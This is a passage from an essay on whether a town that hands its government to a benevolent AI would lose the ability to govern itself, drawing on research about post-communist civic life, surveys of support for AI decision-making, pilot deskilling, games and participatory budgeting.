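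In a 2007 paper, Alberto Alesina and Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln used Germany's division to study how such a state affects people's expectations. They compared East and West Germans' answers to surveys from 1997 and 2002, which asked who should provide for people when they are ill, old or out of work. East Germans were much more likely to choose the state, even after allowing for their lower incomes. The difference was greatest among older people, who had lived longest under communism. East Germans' views were moving towards those of West Germans, and Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln estimated that the gap would take about 20 to 40 years to close.

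Sascha Becker, Lukas Mergele and Ludger Woessmann argued in 2020 that Germany's division was a poorer natural experiment than it appears. The two parts already differed before the war in religion, in how many people were working class and in how many women had jobs. Roughly a fifth of East Germans then left before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, and those who disliked depending on the state were probably keener to go. But the evidence that bears on recovery is the narrowing of the gap, which neither point easily explains.

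People can expect the state to pay their pensions and still govern themselves. Swedes expect a great deal from the state and run one of the world's most stable democracies. Whether people take part in organisations is a better sign of their ability to govern themselves. In 2013, Grigore Pop-Eleches and Joshua Tucker combined 157 surveys from 1990 to 2009, covering 24 formerly communist countries and 42 others. People in the formerly communist countries belonged to fewer civic organisations, and the gap lasted throughout the period.

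Part of the shortfall came from a less religious population, and part from weak economies after 1989. But people who had spent more years under communism also took part less, and years between the ages of 6 and 17 had an especially strong effect. How democratic a country had since become made almost no difference. This fits the erosion claim better than anything from the reservations does, because civic habits were slow to come back even where people had free elections to practise in. Childhood seems to have mattered most, as it did for the infant monkeys who worked for their food.

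The damage may, however, have come from forced participation rather than lack of practice. The political scientist Marc Morjé Howard, who interviewed East Germans and Russians, found that many avoided organisations because communism had pressed them to join so many. Citizens had sat through meetings of unions, youth leagues and party groups that decided nothing. By Pateman's definition this was pseudo-participation, and it apparently put people off genuine participation. Ostrey's AI doesn't make anyone attend meetings, so residents there might be more willing to join a new council, despite having less experience.

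In some countries, democratic institutions recovered faster than civic habits. In Poland, the trade union Solidarity gained about 10 million members within little more than a year of its founding in 1980, after more than three decades of communist rule. Poland, the Czech Republic and Estonia had working democracies by the time they joined the European Union in 2004, though far fewer of their people belonged to clubs and associations than in western Europe. Elections became steadily less free in Russia after 2000, and even sooner in Belarus.

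The length of communist rule might explain the contrast, since it lasted about seventy years in most of the Soviet Union and about forty in central Europe. In 1989 many Poles and Czechs could still remember life before communism, while hardly any Russians could. But Estonia and Poland also had the prospect of joining the European Union, which required their courts and elections to meet certain standards and helped pay for them. East Germany had even more help. It received West Germany's constitution, thousands of its officials and well over a trillion euros. This suggests that a people can rebuild its institutions in ten or fifteen years with a great deal of outside help, and that its civic habits may take a generation longer.

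### Rulers who live on oil

Kulveit and colleagues compare states that would be funded by AI to states funded by oil, whose rulers can do without their citizens' taxes. In a 2001 study of 113 countries between 1971 and 1997, the political scientist Michael Ross found that those more dependent on oil exports were less democratic.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this in 2011. They followed individual countries over much longer periods, some going back to the nineteenth century, and found that countries did not generally become less democratic as their oil income grew. Many oil states had been autocracies before anyone found oil there. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that the harm began only in the 1970s, when governments took over the industry from foreign companies and started collecting most of the profits. The dispute is still open. Norway shows that oil money need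 not weaken an already strong democracy.

Even if Ross is right, these studies measure how much power rulers share, which is very weak evidence of what citizens can do. To find out whether a comfortable life has made citizens less capable, we would have to remove their ruler.

Before Iraq invaded in August 1990, Kuwait's government gave its citizens free health care and secure state jobs and charged them no income tax, while foreign workers did most of the hard labour. It was generous and fairly competent towards its citizens, though much less generous towards the foreigners. The ruling family fled when Iraq invaded. The Kuwaiti political scientist Shafeeq Ghabra described how citizens who stayed baked bread, collected rubbish, and secretly shared out food and money during the seven-month occupation. They organised much of this work through mosques and neighbourhood cooperative shops.

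A generation of comfort had evidently not made Kuwaitis helpless. But they had been electing the boards of their cooperatives for years, and the country had had an elected parliament on and off since the 1960s, so they had more practice than anybody in Ostrey would get. The emergency also lasted only months, and the government in exile provided money. Their competence didn't give them lasting power over their rulers. Parliament returned in 1992, but in 2024 the emir dissolved it and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years.

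## Surveys of whether people want an AI to decide for them

A modern democracy could choose to put an AI in charge, whereas the Kuba did not vote for their kingdom and American Indian tribes did not ask the Bureau of Indian Affairs to run their reservations. Pollsters have asked people about this choice since at least 2019 and have found support ranging from about 4 to 51 per cent, depending largely on the question.

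In 2026, the Collective Intelligence Project, which consults the public about AI, surveyed 1,103 people in 69 countries for the ninth round of its Global Dialogues. Of these, 36.6 per cent agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their elected representatives. But when asked how they would most like their community to make decisions, only 3.7 per cent chose an AI that decides for them. A human who decides for them was chosen by 8.4 per cent, and 49.7 per cent chose an AI that helps them understand the issues while they decide.

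These answers are consistent, because someone can believe that an AI would choose better than a politician and still want to make the choice themselves. At most a tenth of the people who thought an AI would outdo the politicians wanted it to decide.

Even when the question assumed that AI decides more accurately than humans, 70.6 per cent said AI should never set a criminal sentence, and 65.8 per cent said it should never decide the rules everyone lives under. About a third, then, didn't rule out letting an AI make general rules.

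At least 45 per cent of every demographic group agreed with the explanation that humans should decide because they are affected by the decision and the AI "is not affected at all". This reasoning is close to the idea of real responsibility, but applied strictly it would also rule out human judges, because they don't serve the sentences they pass.

People were more willing to give AI a smaller role. About 31 per cent would be comfortable having it write their arguments and 27 per cent would let it present them, but fewer than 10 per cent would send it to a meeting in their place. A third would rather have an AI apply existing rules and reach a quick answer than hold a longer meeting in person.

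The Collective Intelligence Project warns that this was not a representative opinion poll. It recruited people through Prolific, an online research platform, and 67 per cent of them were under 35. They were also more urban and more used to digital technology than most people, which may have made them friendlier to AI. But they had agreed to give their views at length and vote on other people's, so they may have cared more than most about having a say.

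### How the question changes the answer

The Collective Intelligence Project had also asked about elected representatives in 2025, with nearly the same result. Its *How the World Lives with AI* gives 37 per cent agreement for the year, and its *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* gives 38 per cent for August. Another of its reports, *A global snapshot of trust and AI*, says agreement rose slightly with each round, but the August report calls it steady. Each round had about 1,000 people, so chance alone could move the figure by two or three points. "Steady" is therefore the safer description, and it also fits the 2026 figure.

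The 2025 rounds also produced the claim that 58 per cent of people trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. A newsletter, Project Liberty's *Who do you trust more* (2025), reports instead that 58 per cent trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests, and 28 per cent trusted elected officials to do so. This gap doesn't show that people want chatbots to govern, any more than family doctors' top place in the same ranking shows support for government by doctors. In August, about eight in ten people preferred an AI that asks permission before it acts in high-stakes matters such as handling money, even if this makes it slower.

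A poll of young Americans seems to show much more enthusiasm for rule by AI. *41% of Young Voters Would Give Artificial Intelligence Government Power* (2025) describes a survey of 1,496 likely voters under 40, which the polling company Rasmussen Reports carried out with the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank, from 31 October to 2 November 2025. Of those surveyed, 41 per cent supported and 49 per cent opposed a proposal to take power from most human lawmakers and let an advanced AI control most public policy.

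The full question, in Rasmussen Reports' *Toplines* (2025), begins with a statement that many Americans are unhappy with their officials and politicians, followed by a request to suppose that AI continues to improve. It offers no middle option, such as an AI that advises lawmakers, so anyone fed up with Congress could say yes mainly to complain about it.

Robert Wyllie, a political scientist, told The Washington Times that the result reflects dissatisfaction with human government rather than optimism about technology. His explanation is plausible, but the breakdown by ideology doesn't fully fit it. Support was 55 per cent among conservatives and 28 per cent among liberals, although a Republican was president at the time.

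Some of the support may not be real. In the same poll, 35 per cent wanted to give an AI control of all the world's largest militaries. The Pew Research Center has found that young adults in online panels that anyone can join are especially likely to give careless or false answers. In one of its tests, 12 per cent of those under 30 claimed to have a licence to operate a nuclear submarine. Rasmussen conducted its poll partly by telephone, so it may have received fewer such answers, but they could still have added several points to the 41 per cent.

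IE University in Spain has been asking Europeans similar questions for longer. For *European Tech Insights 2019*, it asked 2,576 adults in eight countries how they felt about letting an AI make important decisions about running their country. It reported that 25 per cent were in favour, although the figures it gave for each country average 29 per cent.

Two years later, IE University asked a different question in *European Tech Insights 2021*, and support was 51 per cent, about double the earlier figure. The new question was about reducing the number of national parliamentarians and giving those seats to an algorithm that would use people's data "to maximise your interests". The wording included a promised benefit and left some human members in parliament, and there was no "don't know" option. One of the university's summaries nevertheless described the result as support for "replacing their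 parliamentarians with algorithms".

The new wording can't be the whole explanation, because support barely changed in some countries. It stayed at 31 per cent in the United Kingdom and went from 43 to 44 per cent in the Netherlands, but rose from 26 to 66 per cent in Spain. Spaniards may have had a lower opinion of their parliamentarians, whom only the second question mentioned. If so, the second question partly measured opinions of politicians.

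IE University's *European Tech Insights 2024* asked people whether they would trust an AI app that knew their political opinions to vote for them. About 21 per cent said yes, ranging from 35 per cent of those aged 18 to 24 down to 9 per cent of those over 65. It also asked whether AI should make various official decisions, this time offering AI with some human supervision as a middle option. On welfare payments, 12 per cent wanted a fully automatic system, 46 per cent wanted AI with supervision, and 41 per cent were against using AI. A majority therefore accepted some use of AI, but a larger majority did not want it to decide alone. On parole, 64 per cent were against any use of AI.

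In October 2025, the university's *European Tech Insights 2025* survey asked 3,010 adults in ten countries to choose between a human boss who sometimes makes mistakes and a flawless AI boss. About 90 per cent chose the human. This question comes closest to Ostrey because it assumes that the AI makes no mistakes. But people may not have believed that an AI boss could be flawless. They may also want company and sympathy from a boss, which they don't expect from a tax office.

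| Survey | Proposal or statement | In favour |
|---|---|---|
| IE University, 2019 | AI makes important national decisions | 25% |
| IE University, 2021 | An algorithm takes some seats in parliament | 51% |
| IE University, 2024 | An AI app votes for you | 21% |
| IE University, 2025 | A flawless AI boss instead of a fallible human one | 10% |
| Rasmussen Reports, 2025 | AI takes over from most lawmakers (voters under 40) | 41% |
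| Collective Intelligence Project, 2026 | AI could decide better than representatives | 37% |
| Collective Intelligence Project, 2026 | AI makes community decisions (as first choice) | 4% |

Support tends to be higher when AI would replace politicians, and it almost disappears when people can choose to make the decision themselves with an AI's help. It also depends on the type of question. The 4 per cent in 2026 were picking their favourite arrangement from a list, so the figure probably leaves out some people who would put up with an AI in charge but preferred another option. The Americans had a single proposal to accept or reject, and some who accepted it probably wouldn't seek an AI to take charge.

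Studies that ask the same people about both roles also find that they prefer AI to assist rather than decide. *Democracy by algorithm?* (Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara, 2025) surveyed 990 people in the United Kingdom and 2,117 in Japan, and found more support for AI that helps members of parliament make decisions than for AI that makes decisions in their place. *Support for AI in Public Administration* (2026), by the same researchers, reports that people in both countries are fairly open to AI in routine administration, but less so when decisions are complex or call for discretion.

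### Whether people want to take part at all

If people mainly object to politicians, they might welcome a ruler with no ambitions of its own. The American political scientists John Hibbing and Elizabeth Theiss-Morse made a similar argument about human rulers in *Stealth Democracy* (2002), using focus groups and a 1998 national survey. They argued that most Americans have no strong views on most policies, dislike political arguing and bargaining, and would rather not take part in politics. When such people demand more say, it is usually because they suspect politicians of looking after themselves.

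According to Hibbing and Theiss-Morse, these people would like a decision-maker who understands ordinary lives, has nothing to gain, and works quietly and efficiently. They compare this form of democracy to a stealth aircraft, which is there but hard to see. In their survey, 86 per cent agreed that elected officials should stop talking and take action, and 31 per cent agreed that government would run better if unelected, independent experts made the decisions.

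Ostrey's AI suits these citizens better than any human official could, because it has no career to advance and settles the budget without a public quarrel. But Hibbing and Theiss-Morse thought people still wanted to be able to step in if their rulers began to abuse their position. People in Ostrey can't, so even citizens who never meant to attend a meeting might object to the terms of the handover.

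Michael Neblo and colleagues replied in *Who Wants to Deliberate—And Why?* (2010) that people avoid politics because of how it currently works, not because they dislike participating. They suspected that the statements in the original survey invited agreement, so they added statements for the opposite view, such as that officials should debate thoroughly before making major changes. Large majorities agreed with these too. Many people apparently want both less pointless argument and more careful discussion, and will agree with a statement in favour of either.

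Neblo and colleagues also asked people whether they would join a discussion with their member of Congress, and invited some to real sessions online. Interest was widespread, and greatest among the people least likely to take part in ordinary party politics. This is hard to explain if those people simply want to be left alone. But a single online session is a novelty that someone else organises, and a person could enjoy it without wanting to serve regularly on a local committee.

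More recent surveys fit the reply by Neblo and colleagues fairly well. In the Global Dialogues of 2026, 48.7 per cent said that one of the main things keeping them out of community decisions was the belief that their view would change nothing. The OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) reports that only 31 per cent of people in OECD countries feel the political system lets people like them have a say. When the Collective Intelligence Project asked about an AI that would send people personal reports on how a decision would affect their household, 77.2 per cent said this would make them more likely to take part.

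Saying this in a survey takes no effort, however. Chatbots could already explain a council's plans in August 2025, yet only a little over 5 per cent of that month's survey participants had used AI for civic or community organising. Hibbing and Theiss-Morse also asked mainly about national politics, while the 2026 questions concerned communities, where one person's view counts for more. People might want a say over the local swimming pool but be happy to leave foreign policy to somebody else.

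Both theories predict that Ostrey's public gallery would be empty, either because people dislike politics or because attending changes nothing. If the AI returned the council to the residents, Neblo and colleagues would expect many to come forward because their views would now count, while Hibbing and Theiss-Morse would expect most to look for someone trustworthy to take over. Neither theory accounts for the possibility that residents would by then have lost the ability to run a council.

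### Why an answer today can't predict a habit

Surveys like these can help predict how a town would vote on an AI like Ostrey's. They can also show which powers people would refuse to give up, and criminal sentencing is clearly one. The survey results are also consistent with those of the experiments on decision rights.

But people can be willing to hand over power without having lost the ability to use it. A retired treasurer who is tired of meetings may want the AI to take over and still be the best person to replace it, while someone who insists on deciding everything may never have read a set of accounts. The American poll therefore doesn't show that young voters are becoming unable to govern themselves, and the 2026 survey doesn't show that everyone who wants to decide is able to.

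Refusing an AI today also doesn't show how people would behave after one had served them well for twenty years. Most Stockholm residents opposed charging drivers to enter the city before a trial of the charge began in 2006, but a majority voted to keep it later that year, after they had seen traffic thin out. Longer experience can shape expectations more deeply, as seems to have happened in East Germany. The Collective Intelligence Project itself suspects that attitudes to delegation will change, and warns that handing decisions to AI could become the default.

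People could gradually hand over their decisions even with the survey's most popular option, an AI that helps them understand while they decide. At first, a resident might read the AI's explanation of the ring road and the swimming pool, think it over and vote. After several years of good advice, the same resident may skip to the recommendation. Eventually the vote may become a formality, even though the resident would still tell a pollster that people should decide for themselves. The daily chatbot users who feared becoming dependent but had no plans to use AI less show that people may not act on their stated worries.

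Residents might later say they were content with the arrangement, but that wouldn't settle whether it had harmed them, because people often adjust their wishes to what is available. To learn about their habits, researchers would have to follow a town for years after it began delegating decisions to an AI, and check how many people still came to meetings and how many could still find a mistake in the budget.

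## Whether practice without real consequences can preserve the ability to govern

If Ostrey's residents were losing the ability to govern themselves, a truly benevolent AI would notice and arrange for them to keep in practice. This reply to the erosion claim is hard to dismiss because it is consistent with all the evidence that skills decay, and the decay becomes one more problem for the AI to solve. AI tutors that withhold answers already keep students in practice on a small scale.

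The AI could run drills in which residents deal with invented floods and budget crises. It could encourage games and other difficult pursuits that people choose for their own sake. Or it could hand some real decisions back to the residents and let them live with the results.

### What pilots keep and what they lose

Airline pilots must stay able to fly by hand, although automation normally flies the plane. According to the American aviation regulator's guidance, the FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022), they usually fly by hand only during take-off and landing. But they may need the skill at any moment. In 2009, Air France flight 447 stalled over the Atlantic after faulty speed readings led the automatic system to hand control to the crew. The accident report listed the lack of any training in flying by hand at high altitude as a contributing cause, according to *Collaborative Work with Highly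 Automated Marine Navigation Systems*.

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and switched off different parts of the automation. The pilots had lost little of their skill at flying by hand. Only two of them ever practised with both the autopilot and the display that shows which way to steer turned off. Yet when the pilots flew towards the airport with both off, they left their assigned course only once in 48 chances, though they strayed from an assigned speed seven times.

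The pilots were much worse at the thinking that flying requires. Without the navigation computer, only one of the 16 got through the arrival, the approach and an abandoned landing without a significant error. Six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing, and three went below the minimum safe height. They could still work the old radio equipment, but they failed to check the chart, work out where they were and decide what came next. When the researchers made every speed indicator give false readings, all the pilots said something was wrong, but 15 of them followed the false readings until the stall warning went off.

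Casner and colleagues didn't test pilots who had never used automation, so they couldn't show directly that the pilots they tested had once been better. But in a 1971 experiment, Robert Mengelkoch, Jack Adams and Charles Gainer found the same pattern in newly trained pilots after four months without flying.

Hand-flying skills fade too, though perhaps more slowly. *Flying the Needles* (2016) reports a test of 126 pilots who landed by hand using basic instruments. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, did worse than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted performance better than total experience did. The researchers measured how far pilots drifted from the ideal path, while Casner and colleagues counted only large errors, so pilots may well lose precision long before their flying becomes dangerous.

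Governing a town mostly requires the sort of skill that Casner's pilots had lost. A councillor has to keep track of a long process, notice when a figure can't be right and decide what to do about it. If these abilities fade similarly, even residents who had once governed well would need frequent practice.

### Whether drills work

*Pilots*, a section of the US Code of Federal Regulations, requires airline pilots to fly certain manoeuvres by hand in an advanced simulator every 24 months, including recovery from a stall and flight without reliable speed readings. The FAA also urges airlines to let pilots fly by hand on ordinary flights, sometimes from start to finish. Neither the FAA's guidance nor its European counterpart, EASA's *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), is binding on airlines.

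Drills can fail when they become familiar. Seven of Casner's pilots said they at least sometimes practised with puzzling instrument readings in their regular training, and they handled the failures no better than the rest. With so few pilots, the comparison could easily have missed a real benefit. But in a larger simulator study, *Evaluation of Stall Models for Training*, fewer than a quarter of the airline pilots strictly followed the recovery procedure they had been briefed on when a stall surprised them. The FAA likewise warns that well-known exercises may not measure a pilot's true skill.

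Training can include surprise, however. Ten airline pilots practised engine and rudder failures without knowing which was coming, and nine then landed safely in a test that combined the two in a new way. Ten others practised the same failures with advance notice, and only two landed safely. The test came straight after the training, so it doesn't show how long the advantage lasts. Still, an AI could easily invent a different municipal crisis every month for people to practise on.

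Simulations can also teach people about government. In an American trial reported by Anna Saavedra and colleagues in 2021, schools chosen at random taught advanced courses through projects. In the government course, students acted as candidates, legislators and judges. They were about 8 percentage points more likely than other students to pass the national exam. But passing an exam is much easier than running a town, and students don't have to pay the taxes they vote for in class.

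Airlines have found that simulators can't replace real flights. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025), a trade article about a survey of 23 airlines, quotes the presenter calling simulator training "very forgiving". Respondents said many airlines discourage or forbid flying by hand with passengers aboard, that pilots fear their mistakes will show up in the flight data, and that the least experienced pilots practise least. Even pilots, whose lives may depend on the skill, need rules to make them practise. Ostrey's residents would be practising for an emergency that their AI never allows to happen.

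### Games when no task needs doing

People practise many things they don't need. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer who wants the ball in the hole could carry it there, but accepts rules that forbid this because they make the game possible.

In *The Grasshopper*, Suits imagined a Utopia where machines supply everything. One citizen builds a house by hand because he enjoys carpentry, although the machines would give him one if he asked. By Suits's definition he is playing a game, and so is anyone who works on a scientific problem that the computers have already solved. Suits thought games could make life there worth living. But his main character, the Grasshopper, fears that most people couldn't bear to think their lives were only play, and would persuade themselves that handmade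 houses were better or that the old problems still needed solving.

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that losing paid work is the easier problem, because people could fill their time with other things. The harder one is what he calls deep redundancy, in which machines also offer a shortcut for every effort, removing the practical reasons for exercising, studying or even bringing up one's own children.

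Bostrom argues that people could still have purpose if an AI ran things for them. A person can adopt a goal that requires doing something unaided, such as climbing a mountain on foot. A machine that carried them to the top wouldn't achieve that goal. Other people can supply such goals too. If a grandmother wants a scarf that her grandson knitted himself, no machine can make it for him. Traditions and promises can also give people goals of this kind.

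This suggests a role for the council that doesn't depend on its being good at the job. If the people of Ostrey want to decide about the pool themselves, the AI can't satisfy that wish by deciding for them, however well it decides. But Bostrom is mainly asking whether people in a solved world could live well. People occupied with mountains and scarves might live very well and still lack skills that governing requires, such as reading a budget.

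Some evidence suggests that people still make an effort when a machine could do better. Computers have beaten the best chess players since the late 1990s, and chess remains very popular. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) examined more than five million moves by professional Go players and found that the players' decisions improved after computers overtook them. But Lee Sedol, a former champion, retired in 2019, saying that AI could not be defeated. Those who kept playing still competed against other people for prize money and reputation, so their effort still had consequences, even though a machine could have played the moves.

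People can work less, or less carefully, when their work goes to waste. Dan Ariely and colleagues (2008) paid students to assemble Lego figures, at a rate that fell with each one. Students whose finished figures collected on the desk built 10.6 on average, while those who watched the experimenter take each one apart built 7.2 at the same pay rates. Dana Chandler and Adam Kapelner (2013) hired about 2,500 people online to mark points on medical images. Workers told that their results would be discarded did as much work as those told nothing about its purpose, but did it less carefully. If the AI asked residents to draft a budget every spring and then used its own, they might keep submitting drafts but stop checking the sums.

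Unnecessary work can preserve a skill for centuries if people believe the work matters. Carpenters in Japan have rebuilt the Ise shrine about every twenty years since the seventh century, although a well-kept wooden building lasts far longer. Each rebuilding lets older carpenters train younger ones. War stopped the custom for more than a century before people revived it. But the carpenters build a real shrine that worshippers use, while a mock council in Ostrey would produce nothing that anyone used.

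### A town in charge of its own water

The AI could avoid this problem by letting residents make real decisions. Suppose it puts an elected board in charge of the water supply, and the board sets the charges, hires people and decides when to replace the pipes. If the AI always steps in before anything goes wrong, the board is still only practicing, because its mistakes never harm anyone. If it doesn't, people will suffer harm that the AI could have prevented.

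When people govern with real consequences, their mistakes could do serious harm, and a benevolent AI could hardly allow that harm just to teach them to govern. In May 2000, bacteria from cattle manure got into a well at Walkerton, a Canadian town of about 5,000 people. Seven people died and about 2,300 fell ill. The men who ran the waterworks had for years used too little chlorine and falsified their records, and the elected commissioners who oversaw them had not acted on an inspector's warnings.

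The AI could instead limit the size of the errors it allows. The Walkerton inquiry found that automatic monitors on the well would have prevented the outbreak. They would have left every other decision to the town. Ostrey's AI could likewise shut off contaminated water but let the board waste money, annoy gardeners and leave the taps running brown for a week. The board would then have real responsibility for a wide range of decisions.

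But people behave differently when they know their losses are limited. Suppose maintaining the pipes properly costs each household £50 a year, and without maintenance there is a 1 per cent chance each year of contamination that does £10,000 of harm per household. The expected harm is £100 a year, so a sensible board pays for maintenance. If the AI guarantees that the worst result will be a few days of bottled water, which does the equivalent of £500 of harm per household, the expected harm falls to £5 and a sensible board stops maintaining the pipes. The board would have a reason to start again only if a failure cost each household about £5,000, and the AI would have to impose most of that loss as a lesson.

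The same error can harm some households much more than others. Low water pressure is a nuisance to a gardener but a danger to someone on dialysis at home. The AI could protect the patient separately, but it would have to make many such exceptions, and each would leave the board responsible for fewer consequences. After a bad summer, residents might beg the AI to run the water supply again. It would then have to either refuse for their own good, which would be paternalistic even if it preserved self-government, or agree and end the practice.

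The dilemma is much weaker for decisions that have no correct answer. When the town chooses between the ring road and the swimming pool, the AI can make sure that either one is safe and well built. Some residents will be disappointed, but that would be true whoever decided. The same goes for deciding whose street gets the bypass. Residents could therefore keep these decisions, and practise bargaining and accepting defeat, without much avoidable harm. There is evidence that serving on a jury makes some people vote more, but jury trials are harder to keep because a jury can convict an innocent person whom the AI would have acquitted.

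So limits on errors would preserve much more of the residents' practice at setting priorities than of their practice at preventing disasters. Pettit would add that whoever sets the limits still rules the town. Under his theory, the residents would be freer only if they could change those limits themselves.

Many cities let residents decide how to spend a capped part of the budget. This practice, called participatory budgeting, began in Porto Alegre, Brazil, in 1989. Sónia Gonçalves (2014) found that Brazilian municipalities that adopted it spent a larger share of their budgets on health and sanitation and had fewer infant deaths. But the municipalities had chosen to adopt it, and the study measured results for whole municipalities, so it can't show whether the people who took part became better at governing.

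### Keeping enough people capable

Yao (2026), in *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*, argues that a society using AI needs some people who can build the systems, others who can interpret them, and institutions through which the people affected can challenge and revise them. Without these, it risks what Yao calls capacity dissolution, in which essays, diagnoses and official decisions remain excellent but fewer and fewer people can explain, contest or repair them. Yao proposes giving people regular occasions to use their judgement. For example, a school might ask a student to defend an essay written with AI, instead of marking only the essay.

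This is more manageable than keeping all 20,000 residents fit for the council, but Yao recognises the risk that a few experts keep the skills while everyone else loses any way to use them. Yao also assumes an AI that carries out tasks perfectly but has no authority to choose the goals. Ostrey's AI chooses the goals too, so the town would have to take back that power before most of these capacities were useful.

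Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, want AI to help large numbers of people discuss public questions without deciding anything for them. It could summarise thousands of comments, translate between languages and stop a few loud people from dominating the discussion. AI would make information easier to find, but people would still do the slow work of weighing one another's reasons, because the authors think this is what changes minds. They would also keep AI separate from formal decisions.

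Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues (2024) tested parts of this proposal by having an AI write statements of common ground for small groups of British people discussing divisive issues. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and the groups ended up less divided. But the experiment couldn't show whether people who rely on such help for years can still find common ground without it.

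Medicine may show sooner whether people can maintain skills over the long term. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* proposes that surgeons copy aviation by deliberately maintaining their ability to work without AI and having it assessed periodically. If hospitals did this, researchers could compare surgeons under different rules over whole careers. Nobody has tried anything similar for self-government, such as reserving some decisions for the residents of a town run by an AI or keeping a trained minority ready to take over.

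### What AI developers promise

Companies that make AI systems have published principles on dependence, though for assistants rather than rulers. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, tells Claude not to encourage people to rely on it unless this is in their real interest. It treats some reliance as harmless, depending largely on whether the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who wants working code may not want to learn programming, while someone else may. The constitution also calls paternalism disrespectful, and tells Claude generally to favour people's autonomy over their welfare when they want to do something legal that endangers only themselves.

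The late-2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec tell the company's models to respect a user's decision after raising any concerns, and to avoid encouraging emotional reliance or isolation. They also commit OpenAI not to let anyone use its models to undermine human autonomy or erode civic participation.

As written, both documents would rule out an AI that governs people who can't overrule it. They would do much less to prevent a town from gradually handing everything over to one. A resident who asks an AI to look after the boiler would probably endorse the request on reflection, and so would a neighbour who asks it to check the council's accounts. Anthropic's test is whether reliance is good for the person who asks, so each request could pass even if nobody in the town could still read the accounts.
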